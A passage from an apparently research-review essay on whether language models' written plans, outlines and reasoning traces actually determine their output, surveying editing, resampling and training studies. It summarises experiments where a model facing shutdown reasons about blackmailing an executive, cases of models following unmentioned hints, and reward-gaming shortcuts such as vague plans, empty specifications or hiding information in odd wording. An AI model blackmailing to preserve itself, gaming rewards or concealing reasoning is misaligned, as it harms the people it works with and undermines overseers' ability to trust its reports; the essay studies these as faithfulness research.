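The paper takes the collapse under mismatched preplans as proof that the models genuinely use the preplan. The preplan certainly affects their answers, since Qwen3-4B lost half of its correct answers when the preplan was mismatched. But with the generic preplan, the same model's accuracy fell by only 3 percentage points, or 15 problems out of 500, and the original model scored higher than that with no preplan at all. A model can therefore gain little from a correct preplan and still be misled by a wrong one.

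The conclusion that Qwen3-4B genuinely relies on the preplan therefore needs a qualification. A different preplan can change the model's answers, but for most problems the model did not need the information in the correct preplan because it could work out the answer from the question. A large drop after a swap shows how badly a wrong plan can mislead the model. The gap between results with the model's own plan and results with a generic one is a better guide to how much the right plan contributes.

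That gap was widest for Llama3.1-8B, at 6.4 points, so the weakest of the four models gained the most from its preplans. Llama is also the exception to the paper's claim that the models rely on the preplan's content and not on its order. Shuffling the preplan lowered Llama's score by 8 points, slightly more than removing the content did. The difference between those two conditions is only eight problems and could be chance, but the loss from shuffling is hard to reconcile with the claim.

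Even the mismatched preplans did not fully determine the models' output. Qwen3-4B still found the right answer in at least one of its 16 attempts on 79.2 per cent of problems.

Each of these replacements for the main-street outline would need a different interpretation. If a generic outline, such as "introduction, arguments, conclusion", leaves the share of verdicts unchanged, the specific headings probably have little effect on the verdict on average, though they may still determine which topics the essay covers. If shuffling the headings also shuffles the sections, the essay's structure depends on the outline, whether or not the verdict changes. An outline about school uniforms is a cruder test, because a model that ignores a plan that makes no sense might still follow a sensible one.

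### Editing one choice

Changing a single line is more informative because everything else stays the same. If the experimenter changes "recommendation: keep the street open" to "recommendation: close the street" in an outline and the essay then recommends closing the street, this shows that the essay's recommendation can depend on that line. If the essay still recommends keeping the street open, the model may have taken the recommendation from somewhere else or treated the new line as a mistake.

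Macar and colleagues found that the effect of editing a reasoning trace depends on where the edit comes from. They studied traces in which models, playing an office assistant about to be shut down, decide whether to blackmail an executive. They inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Some sentences were handwritten, and others came from other models or from the same model in a different context. They call these edits *off-policy* because the model would be unlikely to write them at that point. For *on-policy* edits, they had the model generate many candidate sentences from the preceding text and kept those with the intended meaning.

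Off-policy edits mostly had effects close to zero. On-policy edits had larger and more consistent effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the text immediately around them in 24.5 per cent of cases, compared with 11.4 per cent for resampled ones. In the examples given, off-policy sentences often fit badly, and the model continues as if they were absent or soon writes something that overrides them.

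A handwritten edit can therefore make a plan look less influential than it is. The size of the bias is uncertain, because the handwritten and resampled sentences may also have differed in how specific or persuasive they were. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences shifted the model's immediate plan 64.7 per cent of the time and resampled sentences 67.4 per cent, but the two differed much more in their effect on its final decisions.

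An edit can also have an effect merely because it disrupts the text. *LIFT* (2025) describes a replacement that could serve as a control. The replacement is a fact from the same subject area that has little to do with the original step, rewritten by the model in the style of the trace. In the outline, "recommendation: keep the street open" might become "background: the street has forty shops". If this changed the verdict as often as the reversed recommendation did, disruption would explain the change better than the content of the reversed recommendation.

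### Silent corrections

A model can also reject an edit without saying so. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested this with 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, code and law. For each problem, another model wrote plausible but flawed reasoning that led to a wrong answer. The researchers placed this at the start of the tested model's reasoning, let the model continue, and compared the result with what it wrote without the insertion.

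They counted a case only if the inserted reasoning supported a different answer from the model's own. Otherwise, an unchanged answer could mean that the model had either followed the insertion or ignored it. They called a model faithful on a problem if both of its outputs were consistent from reasoning to answer and the insertion changed the position of either the later reasoning or the answer. An output could change position partway through if the model pointed out what had been wrong.

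Across twelve open models, 49.7 per cent of cases failed. The most common reason was inconsistency after the insertion; much less often, the insertion had no effect. In a *silent correction*, the model leaves the flawed reasoning in place and gives an answer that may well be right but does not follow from it.

The pass rate was 28 per cent for mathematics and 24 per cent for code, compared with 70 per cent for legal decisions and 58 per cent for deciding whether to accept a research paper. Han and colleagues suggest that a model must correct a mathematical error to finish the problem, whereas an argument can go in several defensible directions. If so, an essay should be more likely to follow an edited verdict than a calculation is to follow an edited number. The comparison is inexact because fewer than half of the paper-review cases met the condition for being counted.

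The overall failure rate does not measure how often models ignore their reasoning, because it includes cases that most people would call honest corrections. A model that openly identifies the inserted error and returns to its original answer fails under the paper's formula, since neither its position nor its answer has changed. The researchers also used greedy decoding, with one output per condition, so the results do not show how often the same model would follow the error over repeated attempts.

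With a silent correction, the main-street essay might argue for closure in three sections, as the edited outline recommends, and then recommend keeping the street open in its final paragraph. Someone who recorded only the final recommendation would conclude that the essay ignored the edit, although most of the text followed it.

### Resampling the plan

An experimenter can avoid artificial edits by letting the model produce the different plans itself. With the prompt fixed, the model writes many outlines, and then an essay from each. Suppose 60 of 100 outlines recommend closure and 57 of those lead to essays that agree. Of the 40 that recommend keeping the street open, 2 lead to essays for closure. If V is the verdict in the outline and Y the verdict in the essay, the effect is:

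p(Y = for | X, V = for) − p(Y = for | X, V = against) = 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90

This comparison works like a randomised experiment. The prompt and the model are the same every time, so the outlines differ only because the decoder drew different tokens, much as a coin toss assigns patients to a treatment. The essay's tokens are drawn separately, so only the outline can make the two verdicts agree more often in one group than in the other. In records from many users, a shopkeeper's request could influence both the outline and the essay, so agreement between them would be weak evidence that the essay depends on the outline.

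However, the experiment assigns whole outlines rather than single lines. Outlines that recommend closure may also put air quality first, and the order of the headings could influence the essay instead. To isolate the effect of the recommendation, the experimenter can keep the headings fixed and resample only from the point where the recommendation begins. Any reasoning the model writes before the outline also has to stay fixed, since it could determine the verdict in both the outline and the essay.

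Resampling helps little when the model always or almost always writes the same verdict. If the prompt asks for an essay against closure, there may be no outlines in favor of closure to compare. If one outline in a hundred recommends closure, collecting 50 of them takes about 5,000 attempts. In such cases, editing the outline is the only practical test, even though the model may treat the edited text as unnatural.

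Removing an idea from a plan can also fail because the model brings it back. Macar and colleagues measure this as *resilience*, the number of times they have to resample before a sentence's content stays out of the later text. In the blackmail traces, sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds of resampling, and removing them hardly changed the decision. Sentences that set out a plan of action were harder to remove, but removing them had a larger effect, which a single deletion would have underestimated. These plans were inside a reasoning trace, but a verdict deleted from an outline could return in the same way, for example in the essay's first paragraph.

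The same paper describes a way to separate the prompt's influence from that of the written text. The researchers collected reasoning from a model that had followed a hint about the answer to a multiple-choice question without mentioning it. They then moved the opening part of this reasoning to a prompt without the hint and generated 100 continuations. Across 40 questions, the model became more likely to give the hinted answer as it received more of the reasoning, and the increase was usually gradual. The text therefore carried much of the hint's influence, even though no sentence mentioned the hint.

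An experimenter could move outlines between prompts in the same way. If outlines written for a shopkeeper lead to more essays against closure when placed after a neutral prompt, they carry some of the shopkeeper's influence, even if their headings look neutral.

### A protocol for the main-street essay

An edit can create combinations that never occur naturally, while resampling shows how much the text varies anyway. A test of the main-street essay should use both:

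1. Keep the prompt, model and temperature fixed. Turn off any reasoning before the outline, or store it and reuse the same tokens. Generate 100 outlines and one essay from each, and have a judge who sees only the essay record its verdict.
2. Choose 20 outlines that state a verdict, 10 on each side if the model produces enough of both. Generate 10 essays from each, to see how often the verdict changes when the outline does not.
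3. Reverse the verdict line in each outline. Take the new line from the model's own samples at that point, and use a handwritten one only if no suitable sample appears. Generate 10 essays from each edited outline.
4. Do the same with three controls: the original verdict in different words, no verdict line, and an irrelevant fact in its place.
5. Repeat the test with prompts that ask for a particular verdict, so that the edited outline contradicts the request.
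6. Record which side the body of each essay supports as well as its final recommendation, to catch silent corrections.

For each prompt, steps 2 to 4 require 1,000 essays. Essays from the same outline resemble each other, so the analysis should compare the essays from each outline with those from its edited versions and not treat all 1,000 as independent.

The controls matter because different kinds of dependence can produce similar results when the outline's recommendation is reversed. The table gives invented percentages of essays that favour closing the street, for outlines that originally recommended keeping it open.

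| Verdict line | Model needs the line | Line can override the model's own choice | Model ignores the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Same verdict, reworded | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Removed | 47 | 6 | 5 |
| Irrelevant fact | 45 | 6 | 4 |
| Reversed | 94 | 85 | 7 |

In the first pattern, the verdict is close to even without the line, so the line decides it. In the second, the model would have opposed closure anyway, but it follows an outline that supports closure. This resembles the preplan results, where a correct plan helped little and a wrong one did great damage. An experiment with only the original and reversed lines could hardly distinguish these two patterns. In the third, the verdict comes from the prompt or the rest of the outline.

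Step 5 distinguishes system B from system C. If the user asks for an essay against closure and the edited outline recommends closure, a model that writes in favor of closure must have taken its verdict from the outline. An essay against closure is harder to interpret, because even a model that normally copies the outline may have detected the conflict and followed the user's request instead.

Researchers have run parts of this protocol on plans for prose. In the summarisation studies, they edited entity chains and question lists, and removed unsupported items from them. In the story studies, they either removed outlines along with other components or trained separate models without outlines. The resampling and the comparison of natural with handwritten edits come from studies of reasoning traces. None of these studies reversed the verdict in an essay's outline and then generated many essays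 from each version.

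## Good text that departs from its plan

Suppose the outline for the main-street essay ends with a recommendation to close the street, but the finished essay makes a good case for keeping it open. The compliance formulas count this as a missed point. The council may not mind, since it wanted a good essay and may never see the outline. But anyone who uses the outline to understand how the model reached its recommendation needs to know why the essay departed from it.

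### Revision, drift and unused plans

In a *revision*, the model follows the outline until it finds a reason to depart from it. While writing about traffic, for example, it might work out that the diverted cars would pass a primary school. In *drift*, the outline gradually loses its influence, and the essay moves towards what the model would have written without one. An *unused plan* never influenced the choice being examined.

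All of these can lead to the same essay, but resampling could help distinguish them. The table gives invented figures for an essay that recommended against closing the street. Each figure is the percentage of continuations from a given point that recommend closing it.

| Continued from | Revision | Drift | Unused plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the outline | 95 | 95 | 45 |
| End of the section on trade | 94 | 78 | 38 |
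| End of the section on traffic | 12 | 54 | 29 |
| End of the section on air | 8 | 30 | 16 |
| The same point, with the outline repeated | 10 | 85 | 17 |

The odds drop sharply in the section that mentions the school if the model revised its plan, but fall steadily if it drifted, in which case repeating the outline largely restores them. Real results would be less clear. A repeated outline might push the model back towards closure even after it had found a good reason against it, and the sentence about the school might only justify a change that was already under way. An experimenter could check the second possibility by resampling that sentence and seeing whether the odds still fall when the essay never mentions the school.

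In the revision and drift columns, the outline was accurate when the model wrote it, because 95 of 100 essays would have recommended closure at that point. It is still unfaithful about the finished essay's verdict, which the model reached later, though it may be faithful about other choices, such as opening with trade. The unused outline never gave a true account of the verdict, because the essay did not depend on the outline's verdict line even at the start.

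Changing the outline afterwards to "keep the street open" would restore adherence but hide the revision. Keeping the old line and noting where the essay departs from it would be more faithful.

### Plans as resources for action

Suchman (1985), in *Plans and Situated Actions*, argues that people use plans to reason about their actions beforehand and afterwards, but that plans do not generate the actions. In the 1987 book version, Suchman calls it "wrong to imagine plans as controlling actions" (quoted in Svein, 2023, *planer og situert handling*). Suchman considers the vagueness of plans useful because it lets people state an intention without describing exactly how they will carry it out. Suchman compares a plan to a map, which can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller will be looking at the terrain too.

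In *What are plans for?*, Agre and Chapman (1988) develop a similar view for artificial intelligence, in which a plan is a form of communication, like directions from another person. Its user keeps deciding what to do and treats the plan as one resource among others. In their example, three people unfamiliar with the area found a Boston subway station from one sentence of directions, which left out a detour around a fence. They prefer this view to that of a plan as a program, in which a simple mechanism performs each step and returns control to the planner when something goes wrong.

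Agre and Chapman also filmed people playing cooperative video games. A player who heard "Turn left!" often did something else first, such as turning right to kill a monster that would otherwise have shot her in the back. The other player did not see this as disobedience. A literal comparison of instructions with actions would have counted many such cases as failures.

Their program Pengi plays a video game without making or using plans. In one situation, it may make the same four moves as a planning program. The planning program makes the last move because it is step four, whereas Pengi makes it because it detects that kicking an ice cube will probably kill an enemy bee.

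Much of this applies to language models, since an outline is only one of a model's inputs and nothing forces the model to follow it. Agre and Chapman also suggest that using one's own plan is much like using someone else's. This is almost literally true of a language model, which has no private memory of what an outline was supposed to mean.

The comparison with a traveller fits essays less well than it fits agents' tasks. A traveller can see a fence that the directions left out, and a coding agent can read an error message. A model writing an essay without outside sources has only the prompt, the outline and its own text, so it has a good reason to revise its plan only if it works out something new while writing. Models therefore probably have fewer reasons to revise their plans when writing essays than when working as agents.

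How much a plan controls what a model writes also has to be tested, and it depends on the model's training. The summarising models that wrote entity chains followed them so closely that the chains largely determined the summaries. Other models can condition on their plans at every token and still depart from them, as they did in the later chapters of the generated books.

Suchman also warns that people can always explain an action afterwards as if it had followed a rational plan. Readers can make the same mistake when a model departs from its outline. They can usually find something in the essay that would justify the departure, but that does not show that the model departed for that reason.

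### Coding agents with a standard plan

The largest set of measurements comes from Liu and colleagues, who analysed 21,120 runs of programming agents built on four models. Unlike an outline written by the model, the four-step plan for fixing a bug came from the agent software, so it could influence the model's choices but could not record them.

The link between higher compliance and solved bugs was statistically significant only for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, and for GPT-5 mini higher compliance was associated with slightly fewer solved bugs. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug on easy problems and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. Harder problems could therefore raise its compliance while lowering its success. Failure can also lower compliance directly, since a run that crashes early completes neither the plan nor the repair.

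Following the plan sometimes did harm. Without a plan, each model solved 11 to 34 bugs that it had failed to solve with the standard plan. Much of this was chance, and only 4 to 16 bugs per model remained after Liu and colleagues allowed for variation between runs. In those cases, the plan had led the model to write a faulty test for the bug and then patch the code repeatedly without passing the test. With no plan, the same model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, though Liu and colleagues caution that the model may have seen the solution in training.

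Liu and colleagues also tried a plan that put the patch before the test that reproduces the bug. Devstral-small still wrote the test first, and its success fell moderately. They conclude that agents override a poor order for one that works better for them. But Devstral-small usually writes the test first even without a plan, so it may have been following a habit from training. If so, it ignored the planned order rather than considering and revising it.

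The plan influenced DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 even though they did not follow it closely. Both often skipped the reproduction step, yet they solved fewer bugs when the team removed it. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest compliance of the four models but still did much worse with no plan at all.

For DeepSeek-R1, this influence may have little to do with the content of the missing step. On 349 of the 497 bugs, it wrote its tool calls in the wrong format, which led to repeated errors and ended the run. Adding an unrelated final step, a summary of the changes, produced the same failure on 413 bugs. The model seems very sensitive to changes in its instructions. DeepSeek-V3's smaller drop is better evidence that a step can matter even when the agent usually skips it.

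Something similar could happen with an outline. The heading "air" might lead a model to write more about exhaust fumes in the section on traffic, even if it never writes the section on air. A coverage score would not measure this effect.

Liu and colleagues suspected that the plan loses influence as error messages and file contents pile up in the context, so they repeated it every five steps. All four models solved more bugs. Compliance rose for DeepSeek-V3, as expected if the model had been drifting from the plan, but stayed about the same for the others. For those models, the reminders may have helped in another way, such as by drawing the agent back to the task. None of the eight versions of the experiment repeated an unrelated text of similar length, which would have helped separate these explanations.

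### Agents with enforced plans

Oota and colleagues studied agents that wrote their own plans, which makes this case closer to that of outlines. When the plan was supplied only as text, most runs on three of the four benchmarks departed from it. According to the paper's summary, 22 to 45 per cent of runs kept the plan's structure, though Gemma-4-26B fell below that range on software bugs.

Models kept to longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based environment, DeepSeek-V4 kept the structure of 37 per cent of plans with four or five steps and 21 per cent of those with six or seven. Because a single missed step counts as a failure, scores would fall with length even if the model were equally reliable at each step. A model that keeps each step with a probability of 0.8 would score about 37 per cent at an average length of 4.5 steps (0.8^4.5) and 23 per cent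 at 6.5. This effect could explain DeepSeek-V4's decline, but not Gemma's, which was from 50 to 5 per cent.

Some departures were harmless. In one run, the plan was to find a pillow, put it on the sofa and then look for a second pillow. The agent found both on the same armchair, so it didn't need to search again. It can also be unclear whether a run followed its plan. Two people who independently judged 100 runs agreed on only 71.

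Oota and colleagues then built *executors*, control programs that enforce different kinds of plan. They report that these raised DeepSeek-V4's success on ALFWorld from 0.48 to 0.92. Judging from the figures for that model, much more than plan adherence seems to have contributed to the gain.

| How the agent worked | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No written plan | 0.44 |
| Plan supplied as text | 0.48 |
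| Three runs without a plan, with a judge choosing one | 0.53 |
| Fixed plan, no replanning | 0.56 |
| One step at a time, with replanning | 0.63 |
| Whichever kind of plan the model chose | 0.72 |
| Subgoals delegated to separate workers | 0.84 |
| Up to four plans tried separately, with a judge choosing one run | 0.92 |

The best executor has the model write several competing plans, carries out each from a fresh start, and uses a judge model to pick the most promising run. The extra attempts and the choice between them don't explain the whole gain, because three plan-free runs with the same judge reached only 0.53. Counting a task as solved if any of those three runs succeeded would still give only 0.60. Having different plans to try probably helped, but the result does not isolate the effect of sticking to a plan.

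With the fixed plan, which comes closest to isolating adherence, the model scored only 0.08 higher than it did with its plan as text. Qwen3.6-35B gained 0.01. Gemma improved much more, from 0.15 to 0.52, but it had solved only 0.11 of the tasks with no plan. The generic control loop evidently worked poorly for Gemma, and the executor may have corrected this.

Letting the agent revise its plan had mixed effects compared with holding it to a fixed one. On ALFWorld, replanning after each step beat the fixed plan for all three models. On software bugs, replanning helped DeepSeek-V4 slightly but did worse than the fixed plan for the other two.

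### Summaries that follow inaccurate plans

For prose, the closest evidence comes from *Exploration of Plan-Guided Summarization for Narrative Texts* (2025). Grenander, Varia and colleagues trained Phi-3.5-mini, a small open model, to summarise short stories and television transcripts. Some versions learned to list the main events before writing the summary. Others learned to write plans and summaries as separate tasks, and wrote their summaries with no plan in the context.

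Planning did not considerably improve the summaries. On a standard measure of word overlap with human summaries, the model without plans scored 51.5 on the short stories. The version that learned both tasks separately scored 51.7, and the one that wrote its plan first scored only 39.1. Part of that drop occurred because the plans were sometimes so long that the model reached its output limit before finishing the summary.

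Two of the researchers also checked summaries of five stories by hand. The table gives their results as percentages. The last row is for the version that normally writes its own plan first, but here it used a plan from Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead.

| Version | Main events covered | Claims supported by the story | Plan points in the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 47 | 75 | – |
| Plan written first | 43 | 74 | 92 |
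| Plan and summary written separately | 57 | 74 | 72 |
| Plan from Claude | 74 | 85 | 88 |

The summaries followed their plans closely, but the plans contained invented details, which then appeared in the summaries. Accuracy was no better than without a plan. With Claude's plans, adherence fell slightly while coverage and accuracy rose.

Summaries that the model wrote without seeing the plans still contained 72 per cent of the plans' points, compared with 92 per cent when it wrote the plan first. Much of the 92 per cent may therefore come from the model picking similar events both times because it is summarising the same story.

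Coverage rose from 43 to 74 per cent when Claude's plans replaced the model's own, which is better evidence that the summaries depended on the plans. Some of the gain may have come from the output limit, since the model no longer had to write a plan and had more room for the summary. Claude's plans also had an unusual advantage because Claude made them from human-written summaries. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only five stories, and larger models may write more accurate plans.

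### What quality can show about a plan

An essay's quality alone does not show whether the model followed its outline. A good essay may come from a good outline that the model followed, a poor one that it revised, or one that it ignored. A poor essay may come from a bad outline that the model followed faithfully.

Comparing the quality of text written from different plans is more informative. If the same model writes better or worse text when only the plan changes, the text depends on the plan in some way. But unchanged quality doesn't show that the text is independent of the plan. Suppose that reversing the outline's recommendation reverses the verdict of every essay, and that the model argues equally well for either side. The average quality will stay the same, so an experimenter who recorded only quality scores would miss that every verdict depends on the outline.

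Comparing quality can also help show whether departures are worthwhile. An experimenter could return to the point where each essay left its outline, resample until a continuation followed the outline, and have readers compare the two versions without knowing which was which. If readers consistently preferred the original essays, the departures improved the text. That would still not show that the model had detected a flaw in the outline, because it might, like Devstral-small with its tests, have habits that work better than the plan.

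## Whether training for adherence makes plans faithful

A developer whose model often departs from its plans can train it to follow them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many texts, a program or judge model scores them, and training makes high-scoring texts more likely. Adding a reward for adherence should bring essays closer to their outlines. The argument that this also makes the outlines faithful has three premises:

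1. The reward makes the text match the plan.
2. The text matches because the model takes its choices from the plan.
3. If the model takes its choices from the plan, the plan gives a true account of them.

*Knowing What to Solve Before How* makes roughly this argument when it credits its adherence reward with making models rely on their preplans. However, its experiments swapped preplans only in fully trained models, so they cannot show which part of the training mattered.

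Training usually increases whatever it rewards, so it is reasonable to expect that training for adherence will make outputs match their plans more closely. It is less certain that a plan the model uses will also be a true account of why it produced the output. In system C, the model takes the essay's verdict from the outline, but the user's request had already determined that verdict. An outline can also include a verdict without the reason for it.

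The weakest premise is that a match between the plan and the later text shows that the model used the plan, because an adherence reward depends only on the two finished texts. *Plan Before Search* (2026), for example, trains agents that look up documents to answer questions. Part of the reward is the average word overlap between each step of the plan and the reasoning the agent writes for that step. The overlap is the same whether the agent followed the plan or would have written the same reasoning without it.

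### Three ways to earn the reward

Write R(P, Y) for the reward when essay Y follows outline P. Training tries to raise the average reward:

J = Σ_P p(P | X) Σ_Y p(Y | X, P) · R(P, Y)

A standard method, the policy gradient, changes the model's weights in the direction given by the average of:

R(P, Y) · [∇ log p(P | X) + ∇ log p(Y | X, P)]

Each ∇ term is the change in the weights that would make a piece of text more likely. When an outline and an essay match well, training therefore makes both the outline and the essay that followed it more likely. The formula does not favour changing the essay over changing the outline.

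Suppose half of a model's outlines for the main-street essay recommend closure and half oppose it, but 80 per cent of its essays oppose closure whatever the outline recommends, so outline and essay agree half the time. The table shows three ways training could raise that figure.

| What changes | Outlines | Essays | Agreement | Effect of reversing the verdict line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Half for closure, half against | 80% against | 50% | None |
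| The text bends to the plan | Half for closure, half against | Same side as the outline | 100% | The essay's verdict reverses |
| The plan predicts the text | All against | 80% against | 80% | None |
| The plan grows vaguer | "Recommendation", with no verdict | 80% against | 100% | There is no verdict to reverse |

An essay depends on its outline only if the outline changes what the essay says, and that change can make the essay worse. Gu and colleagues point out that a rigid outline leaves little room for revision in stories, and that early inconsistencies in a plan spread to later stages. A model trained to match its outline might recommend closing a road, as planned, even after working out that the diverted cars would pass a primary school.

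An outline that only predicts the essay is still useful as a forecast. A related shortcut is to put so much of the finished text into the plan that matching it is trivial. To prevent this, *Knowing What to Solve Before How* also penalises preplans that work out the solution.

Vague plans have a close parallel in program verification, where software checks a program against a formal specification of what it must do. *SpecRL* (2026) trains a model to write such specifications. It gives empty specifications no reward, because they can pass the check and would otherwise outscore meaningful attempts that fail. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the specifications came with the task, and some were so weak that a program could earn the full reward by returning a constant.

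A developer could likewise give no reward to outlines that lack a verdict. But an outline with the line "recommendation: balance the needs of shops and residents" might pass a crude check for a verdict and still fit an essay arguing for either side.

Keeping the plan fixed is a more thorough remedy. *PilotRL* (2025) first trains an agent on plans from another model, such as DeepSeek-V3, and gives 2 points for full compliance with the current step, 1 for partial compliance and 0 for none. Because the agent doesn't write the plan, it cannot earn these points by making the plan vaguer or more predictable. It may still earn them without reading the plan if the task makes the plan easy to guess. For example, if outlines for shopkeepers nearly always recommend keeping the street open, a model can write an essay that matches the outline by taking the verdict from the prompt.

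### A writer that sees only the plan

Deleting the prompt before the model writes the main text removes that option. Viteri and colleagues did this with reasoning traces, and the design guarantees that:

H(Y | X, P) = H(Y | P)

Anything the text takes from the prompt has to pass through the plan, so someone who has read the plan can learn nothing more about the text from the prompt. System B becomes impossible, because the model no longer has the user's request when it writes the essay.

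Viteri and colleagues rewarded their model for reasoning that made the correct answer more likely than the original model's reasoning did. Across five sets of questions, the trained model answered 66.6 per cent correctly on average, compared with 70.2 per cent for a version that could still see the question. The gap varied widely between sets. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, accuracy was 55.5 per cent without the question and 68.7 per cent with it, but on a set of science questions it was slightly higher without the question.

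They also ran a test closer to prose. The model read 200 tokens of a Wikipedia article, wrote up to 50 tokens of notes, and then predicted the next 100 tokens from the notes alone. Damaging the notes lowered the probability of the real continuation more than it did for a model that could also see the article. The extra loss in log-probability averaged 0.24 when a fifth of the notes were damaged and 0.98 when all of them were. Some of this difference follows directly from the design, since a model that sees only its notes has no other information about the article.

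A model could in principle evade the restriction by hiding information in odd wording. Viteri and colleagues discouraged this by penalizing text that strayed from what the original model would usually write. They also found that the model's reasoning helped other models predict the answers, including GPT-2, which is probably too weak to decipher an elaborate code.

Viteri and colleagues claim only that the reasoning is sufficient for the answer. The guarantee does not establish where the model chooses that answer. They concede that a model could work it out while reading the question and then write reasoning to fit it, as in system C.

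The guarantee also doesn't cover choices that the plan leaves open. Suppose the outline is "closing the main street to cars: trade, traffic, air, recommendation". The model can write an essay from this without seeing the prompt, but it still has to pick a verdict while writing. If users asked for a particular side, training would push the model to put the verdict in the outline, because otherwise the essay would often argue the wrong side. If the request were neutral, an essay on either side would earn the same reward, so training wouldn't push the model to include its verdict in the outline.

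A plan-only writer, which sees the plan but not the prompt, makes the text depend more on the plan. The plan also has to record more of what the text takes from the prompt, but it can still omit the model's reasons. For example, the writer can work from "Keep the street open" even if the model chose that side because the user owns a shop. Adherence could also still be poor, because the writer can drift away from the plan even when it has no other instructions. For essays, the outline would have to be much longer, because it would also need to specify the subject, the audience, the length and any facts the user supplied.

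### Training on altered reasoning

*LIFT* leaves the question in place and tries to make the model rely on its reasoning anyway. For each step of a reasoning trace, it substitutes an irrelevant fact, lets the model continue from there, and measures how much less likely the original answer has become:

score = log p(answer | question, original trace) − log p(answer | question, altered trace)

A score of 1 means the answer is about 2.7 times less likely after the change. *LIFT* keeps the altered traces with scores between 0.5 and 8, because the model typically ignores or corrects the change at lower scores and writes nonsense at higher ones. It then trains the model on what the model wrote after the altered step, with more weight on high-scoring traces. It does not train the model to write the irrelevant fact.

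The paper tested three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The table compares each with a version trained only for accuracy. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that require combining facts.

| Model and test | Score before → after | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 1.16 → 1.71 | 50% → 41% |
| Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | 0.07 → 0.72 | 77% → 84% |
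| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 0.58 → 1.33 | 90% → 87% |
| Qwen3-8B, StrategyQA | 0.09 → 0.45 | 87% → 91% |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 0.59 → 1.12 | 90% → 90% |
| Qwen3-4B, StrategyQA | 0.03 → 0.58 | 87% → 86% |

Here "before" means the accuracy-trained version and "after" means the *LIFT* version. The paper reports no significant change in accuracy, but Mistral-7B lost nine points on GSM8K, more than the stated margins of error. The comparison may also overstate *LIFT*'s benefit. The accuracy-trained models learned from examples that contained only final answers, which could have made them rely less on their reasoning than the original models did.

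The gains also appeared when the researchers cut the reasoning short instead of altering it. For Mistral-7B on GSM8K, the score on this truncation test rose from 3.95 to 5.32. This is good evidence that the training affected more than the model's reaction to inserted facts.

A higher score is not always an improvement. In one example, Qwen3-4B was asked whether playing happy hardcore, an energetic kind of dance music, at a funeral would be unusual. The question included all the facts needed to answer it. Before *LIFT*, replacing steps in the model's reasoning had no effect on its correct answer. After *LIFT*, replacing a step made the correct answer about 20 times less likely. The model now depends on its reasoning, but it is also easier to mislead with an irrelevant sentence.

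*CRoS* (2026) similarly argues that tests that inject errors into reasoning may measure sensitivity to the changed information rather than reliance on the steps. It proposes shuffling the steps instead, which keeps their content intact. Shuffling suits a calculation, where later steps need earlier results, but it would miss dependence on a verdict line that has the same effect anywhere in the outline.

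*LIFT* also has a tradeoff between accuracy and dependence. It adds the correct answer to some of the altered traces and trains the model on that answer too, which may teach the model to answer correctly despite what it has just written. Without training on answers, Qwen3-8B's score on GSM8K was higher (3.14 instead of 1.33), but its accuracy was lower (39 per cent instead of 87).

Another way to train for dependence is to reward it directly. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, tried this on Qwen3-8B, which had to decide whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. The reward was:

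reward = 1[decision correct] × (1 + 0.3 × dep)

The first factor is 1 for a correct decision and 0 otherwise. The term dep is 1 if cutting the model's reasoning short changes its decision. Training with this reward did not increase dependence, even as measured by dep.

Mendi and Bent's explanation is that the model could earn the bonus by depending on having some reasoning there, whatever it contained. Without reasoning, the model chose to speak almost every time. Cutting its reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with meaningless filler of the same length changed even more. They suggest that future rewards should control for this dependence, for example by comparing the model's reasoning with filler.

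For the main-street essay, the equivalent of *LIFT* would be to alter the verdict line and train the model on essays that follow the new one. This would conflict less with accuracy because there is no correct verdict. Such training could improve both adherence and dependence, but it would not train the model to add what the outline leaves out, such as the influence of the user's shop.

### Plans that the prompt does not predict

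A model has little reason to read its plan if it can already guess what the plan contains. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as a Distribution*, tested this idea on simulated robots. The case is rather different from an outline, because the plan is a short list of numbers that specifies, for example, which object to pick up. They measure how predictable the plan's decision is with a *redundancy score*:

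redundancy = 1 − H(y | c) / ln m

Here y is the decision, c is the robot's internal representation of what it sees and the instruction, and m is the number of options. A probe estimates H(y | c), the uncertainty that remains about the decision once c is known. A score near 0 means c carries little information about the decision, and one near 1 means c almost determines the decision.

The formula also applies to outlines. In the earlier example of shopkeepers and cyclists, the prompt leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the outline's verdict, out of a possible 1 bit. The redundancy is 0.53, so the model could learn to get most verdicts right without reading the outline.

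In their matched comparison, Cercola and colleagues changed only the demonstrations used for training. In the original set, the scene partly predicted which of two bowls the robot would choose, and the redundancy was 0.47. The new set showed both choices in the same scene, which reduced the redundancy to 0. They then gave the robot plans that named one bowl or the other and examined the runs in which it grasped a bowl.

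| Demonstrations | Redundancy | Followed a plan for bowl 1 | Followed a plan for bowl 2 | Effect of switching the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.47 | 90% | 29% | 0.19 |
| Both choices in each scene | 0 | 97% | 67% | 0.65 |

The last column shows how much more often the robot went for a given bowl when the plan named that bowl than when it named the other. This difference rose in all six repetitions of the training. In a separate test with five mixtures of the two sets, the effect was always larger when redundancy was lower.

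This supports the principle, though the new demonstrations may also have given the robot practice with a bowl it had seldom reached for. None of the team's four advance predictions about the size of the effects was correct. Adding the plan lowered the rate of successful grasps by about 25 percentage points with the original demonstrations and 27 with the new ones.

A developer could apply the same idea to essays by pairing each prompt with two outlines that differ only in their verdict, and each outline with an essay that follows it. The model could not then predict the essay's verdict from the prompt alone, so it would have to use the outline. Plans derived from finished books have a similar advantage because they contain many details that the prompt does not.

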